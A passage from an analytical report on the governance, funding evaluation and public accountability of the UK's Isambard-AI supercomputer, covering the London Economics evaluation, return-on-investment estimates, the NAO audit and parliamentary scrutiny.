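The terms are much firmer about the university's duties. The university must spend the grant as the offer letter specifies, keep a policy on conflicts of interest and carry out due diligence on its partners. It must also report any formal investigation into misconduct within a month. The funder can visit the team, ask for progress reports and inspect the accounts.

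The terms are weaker on how people use the machine. They make the university and the funder jointly responsible for identifying ethical issues in "the Project", but define the project as buying, running and managing access to the computer, and expressly exclude users' own research. Ethical scrutiny of that research therefore depends largely on how users get access. Ethics was one of the criteria for the Innovator and open access competitions, but isn't among those for Gateway, Rapid Access or Sovereign AI, although all three involve some compliance or due diligence checks.

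Although BriCS can't give national projects extra computing time, the university can cut off their access. It can stop a running program to protect the system, suspend users who seem to be breaking the rules, and close their accounts after a serious breach. UKRI can also prompt a suspension.

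## Who checks whether the money is well spent?

The main check on the money so far has been an evaluation of the whole AI Research Resource by London Economics, a consultancy that the government hired in February 2025. DBIST published it in November 2026, alongside a study of the economic return from public spending on AI computing. The National Audit Office (NAO), which audits public spending on Parliament's behalf, reported on research infrastructure in March 2026 but didn't examine Isambard-AI. MPs and peers have questioned ministers about the machine, but the answers have been short.

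### The £265,000 evaluation

UK SBS awarded London Economics the contract on 12 February 2025, after a small competition among suppliers on an approved list. The contract was worth £265,223.81 and ran until 30 March 2026. That is about 0.1% of the programme's £250 million, and roughly the cost of running Isambard-AI for six days.

The evaluators had to find out whether AIRR had improved public access to computing power, and whether this had led to more scientific output, a more skilled AI workforce, wider use of AI and safer AI. They also had to establish what went well and badly in setting it up. The award notice doesn't mention value for money, or whether a cheaper approach, such as buying time from cloud companies, would have worked as well.

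It was too early to answer some of these questions. Isambard-AI officially launched five months into the contract, which left less than nine months of full service to study. A team that got its first hours in autumn 2025 might well have published nothing by the following March. Kendall (2025), the Science Secretary at the time, similarly told the Commons science committee in a December 2025 letter that the benefits of investment in science and technology can take years or even decades to appear. DBIST calls the London Economics report a baseline evaluation, meaning that later studies can measure change against it.

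According to Salmon, the evaluators judged the early stages a success and called the speed and efficiency of the set-up "remarkable" compared with the several years that government infrastructure usually takes. That seems fair, since Isambard-AI officially launched 22 months after ministers announced it, though this was about a year later than they had promised. Part of the speed came from giving suppliers two weeks to bid, and only one bid came in. Judging whether the money was well spent would require weighing the time saved against the lack of competition, and Salmon mentions no finding on that.

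Universities used AIRR most, with 414 projects from 43 institutions, which suggests that access spread well beyond Bristol and Cambridge. But project counts don't measure how evenly the universities shared the machines, because one project might have 10,000 GPU hours and another a million.

The other main evidence is a survey of users, although Salmon doesn't give the number of respondents or the response rate. The vast majority said the benefits of AIRR outweighed the time and resources they had spent on getting access. That is an easy test to pass, because users don't pay for their hours and were weighing the benefits only against the trouble of applying. It doesn't show whether the benefits justify the £250 million cost to taxpayers.

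About two-fifths of users said that access had led to new innovations, products or services. That's a high proportion for such a young facility, but "innovations" could mean anything from a product on sale to a new technique in an unpublished paper. The respondents were also judging their own work, and had a reason to speak well of a free service they might want to use again. People who applied and failed, or never applied, could have described the facility differently. A stronger test would compare successful applicants with similar ones who narrowly missed out. UKRI selects applicants for some awards partly at random, which would make this comparison unusually easy because only chance separates some successful applicants from unsuccessful ones.

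London Economics also found that the people who ran and managed the machines had gained skills, and that AIRR had made it easier for universities and companies to work together. Salmon reports nothing on safer AI, although the contract covered it and in 2023 ministers had made safety central to their case for the spending.

The dates help reconcile the evaluators' finding that AIRR had so far met demand with later complaints of a shortage. Start-ups sent their large number of requests to Sovereign AI in roughly the three months up to June 2026, so most of them probably arrived after the evaluation contract had ended.

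### How independent was it?

London Economics is a private company with no obvious stake in Isambard-AI, but it was working for the government on a government programme and had other work from the same department. According to *UK High-Performance Computing for AI*, a questionnaire for users by Technopolis and London Economics, DSIT had commissioned the two firms to estimate how much computing power the UK would need for AI up to 2035. London Economics therefore helped both to judge the existing machines and to estimate the need for more. A consultancy in this position has a commercial reason to stay on good terms with its client. Nothing suggests that this affected the findings, and government departments often go back to firms that know a subject.

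Technopolis acknowledged that the survey for its demand study probably over-represented people who already used national facilities, because of how it had invited responses. The study estimated that national programmes met around 15 per cent of the UK's demand for advanced computing. It also estimated total demand at 33 billion GPU hours a year or more, and 15 per cent of that would be about 5 billion hours. Isambard-AI can supply at most 48 million a year. The 15 per cent therefore can't be a share of that total, and may instead reflect how respondents divided their own work.

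### Six pounds for every pound

The study that DBIST published alongside the evaluation has a central estimate of £6 in economic returns for every £1 of public spending. This covers the UK's investments in AI computing in general, so multiplying Isambard-AI's £225 million by six would not give a valid estimate of its benefit. Salmon doesn't explain how the estimate was calculated, but most of it must be a forecast, since Isambard-AI had been in full service for only 16 months when the study came out.

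Two other official figures are higher. DSIT estimated that every £1 of civil public research spending produces £8 in net benefits over the long run, a figure that Kendall repeated to the committee. DSIT calculated this return for civil research as a whole, to capture effects that studies of individual programmes miss. The University of Edinburgh's *Supercomputer delivers £8 for every £1 spent* reports that an independent evaluation of ARCHER2, the national supercomputer in Edinburgh, found a return of £8.30 per £1.

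The methods probably differ too much to conclude that AI computing is a worse than average use of research money, as a face-value comparison would imply. The methods also make the £6 figure weak evidence that Isambard-AI was good value for money.

The ARCHER2 figure depends heavily on what the evaluators counted. They attributed about £3.7 billion of benefits to academic research done on the machine, including companies' later use of that research, and another £517 million to spin-out companies, new products and services, and trained staff who moved into industry. At £8.30 of benefit per £1 of public spending, the total of about £4.2 billion implies that around £500 million was spent. But ARCHER2 itself seems to have cost only about £75 million to build and maintain, since the NAO expects its £750 million successor to cost around ten times as much.

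The evaluators presumably also counted other public money, such as the grants of the researchers who used ARCHER2. That would be right, because a supercomputer produces nothing without people to write the programs and interpret the results. If the AI study left out those people's salaries but included all the benefits of their work, its figure of £6 is too high. If it included the salaries, the return comes from the research as a whole, and only part of it is due to the computer.

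Officials give such ratios little weight when they choose what to build. The National Audit Office's *DSIT's investment in research infrastructure* (2026) explains that UKRI relies mainly on judgements of scientific merit, because the benefits of a single new facility are hard to predict and price.

### An audit that left out Isambard-AI

The NAO is independent of government, which makes it a tougher check than a consultancy working for a department. For this report its staff interviewed officials at DSIT and UKRI between March and December 2025, read business cases and visited six facilities, including ARCHER2. The report doesn't mention Isambard-AI or AIRR, so its criticisms apply to how UKRI works in general and may or may not hold for Bristol.

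When the NAO examined one UKRI project, an upgrade to a research aircraft, it found that UKRI had spent £46 million of the £49 million budget before deciding to take the aircraft out of service. The original business case had described the upgrade as "very low risk", although nobody had yet done detailed feasibility studies. Isambard-AI has not been taken out of service, but no one outside government has published a comparable examination of its business case.

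The NAO described the funding of research infrastructure as fragmented. UKRI spent £1.17 billion on it in 2024–25 through several separate budgets, and didn't manage its facilities as a single portfolio. This makes it harder for officials to move money from a struggling project to a more important one. The NAO saw no sign of UKRI stopping or slowing projects to free up money for more important ones until December 2025.

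It's hard even to find Isambard-AI in the NAO's figures. UKRI's budget line for digital research infrastructure came to about £89 million over the three years to March 2025. The university's contract with HPE alone was worth almost twice that, and DSIT had said in August 2024 that the money for AIRR had already been distributed. Most of the grant must therefore be recorded under another heading or fall outside the NAO's breakdown.

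UKRI also had no specific guidance on how to monitor the performance of research infrastructure, including what operators should measure or how often they should report, and no central register of how its facilities were performing. DSIT told the NAO that this made it harder to understand the whole system and to report to the public. AIRR has had its own evaluation, but the NAO's example of good practice involved more regular monitoring. The Arts and Humanities Research Council collects quarterly figures from CoSTAR, a network of laboratories for the creative industries, on measures such as patents, jobs and public engagement, along with accounts of what has gone well or badly.

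### Slow on supercomputers, quick on quantum

The NAO's strongest criticism on computing was that DSIT and UKRI had been too slow to replace ARCHER2. Government reviews in 2021 and 2023 both called for a plan to replace old systems, but the government didn't publish one until July 2025. ARCHER2 was due to close in November 2026, at least 13 months before its successor would be switched on. UKRI expects to limit the disruption by funding a small number of extra computers and giving priority to the researchers affected.

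According to the NAO, British supercomputers have lagged behind those in other countries, and ARCHER2 had fallen from 22nd in the world in 2021 to 88th. This is true of the general scientific machines the auditors were discussing, but it leaves out the country's best result, Isambard-AI's 11th place in the November 2025 ranking. The omission matters because DSIT and UKRI could have cited Isambard-AI as evidence that they can build a large computer quickly, and the auditors could have tested whether that speed was good value.

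Delay makes a supercomputer less valuable, because these machines often need replacing after around five years. ARCHER2 opened 18 months late, and the NAO calculated that it would have been the 13th fastest in the world had it opened on time. The same reasoning applies to Isambard-AI, though the NAO didn't extend it that far. The full machine was delayed by a year, during which most of its users had no access to its chips while the chips' advantage over others shrank.

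The NAO chose the National Quantum Computing Centre in Oxfordshire as its example of quick action. Officials adapted their usual approval process so that some work could start early, and planned the first five years in detail while leaving later ones open. The Treasury then approved at least £287 million over ten years. The centre was one of only two DSIT programmes with a budget extending beyond the current spending period. Isambard-AI has no such commitment after its grant ends, even though AI, like quantum technology, was on DSIT's list of six "frontier technologies".

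### What ministers tell Parliament

Parliamentarians can get accurate but limited information by asking written questions. In April 2026 one asked how much computing capacity Isambard-AI and Dawn had in July 2024, July 2025 and April 2026. Narayan replied six days later with the number of chips. Isambard-AI had about 5,448 on both later dates, and Dawn had about 1,024 Intel chips. In July 2024 neither machine was fully operational, though around 400 of Dawn's chips were open to early users.

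The answer included no information about cost or how much of the capacity people were using, but the question wasn't about either. The answer was less complete about the summer of 2024. Narayan wrote only that Isambard-AI "remained under construction", without mentioning the 168 chips that the Bristol team had installed that March for its own early users.

Broader questions tend to get less specific answers. In February 2026 a peer asked what the government was doing to improve access to AI computing, and Baroness Lloyd of Effra replied that AIRR was live and free to use.

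The Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee can press harder, because it can call ministers in and follow up in writing. It asked Kendall how she would measure the success of her department's spending, including how much private investment followed public investment in AI. Kendall replied that the measures would depend on each programme's objectives and could include patents, publications, citations, private investment, productivity and jobs. She didn't set a target for AIRR in that part of the letter. Seven months later the government abolished her department, so DBIST must now decide whether to keep her promises on transparency.

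### Figures that don't appear regularly

There doesn't seem to be a regular official report on who uses Isambard-AI or what it costs to run. Most of the available figures come from one-off studies, journalists or the organisations that run the programme.

| Information | Best public figure | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly running costs | About £15 million | TechFinitive, July 2025 |
| Share of capacity in use | More than 90 per cent | Olson, December 2026 |
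| Companies' share of time | Roughly a quarter | Olson, December 2026 |
| University projects across AIRR | 414 | London Economics, November 2026 |
| Hours awarded to start-ups | None; only the hours requested | Sovereign AI, June 2026 |
| Time reserved for the AI Security Institute | None | |

Even the official spending totals are hard to follow over time. In June 2026 the government's guidance for applicants, *AIRR advanced supercomputers for the UK*, put the investment in Isambard-AI and Dawn at about £350 million. By October UKRI was giving a similar figure for Isambard-AI and Zenith. The two Cambridge machines, Dawn and Zenith, are unlikely to have cost the same, so officials may have changed the name without updating the total.

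The University of Bristol's *One year of Isambard-AI, the UK's fastest AI supercomputer* describes a project led by University College London to train language models for Welsh, Scots Gaelic and Cornish, and another that uses cameras to spot early signs of illness in dairy cows. Both sound worthwhile, but the university, which runs Isambard-AI, chose the examples, so readers can't tell how typical they are.

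UKRI and the university probably hold most of the missing figures already. BriCS has to count GPU hours to enforce each project's quota, and applicants tell UKRI what kind of organisation they work for, so publishing a quarterly table of hours by sector would take little extra work. Electricity costs might be harder to release if the university's supplier insists on keeping its prices confidential, but an annual total for running the machine wouldn't have to reveal them.
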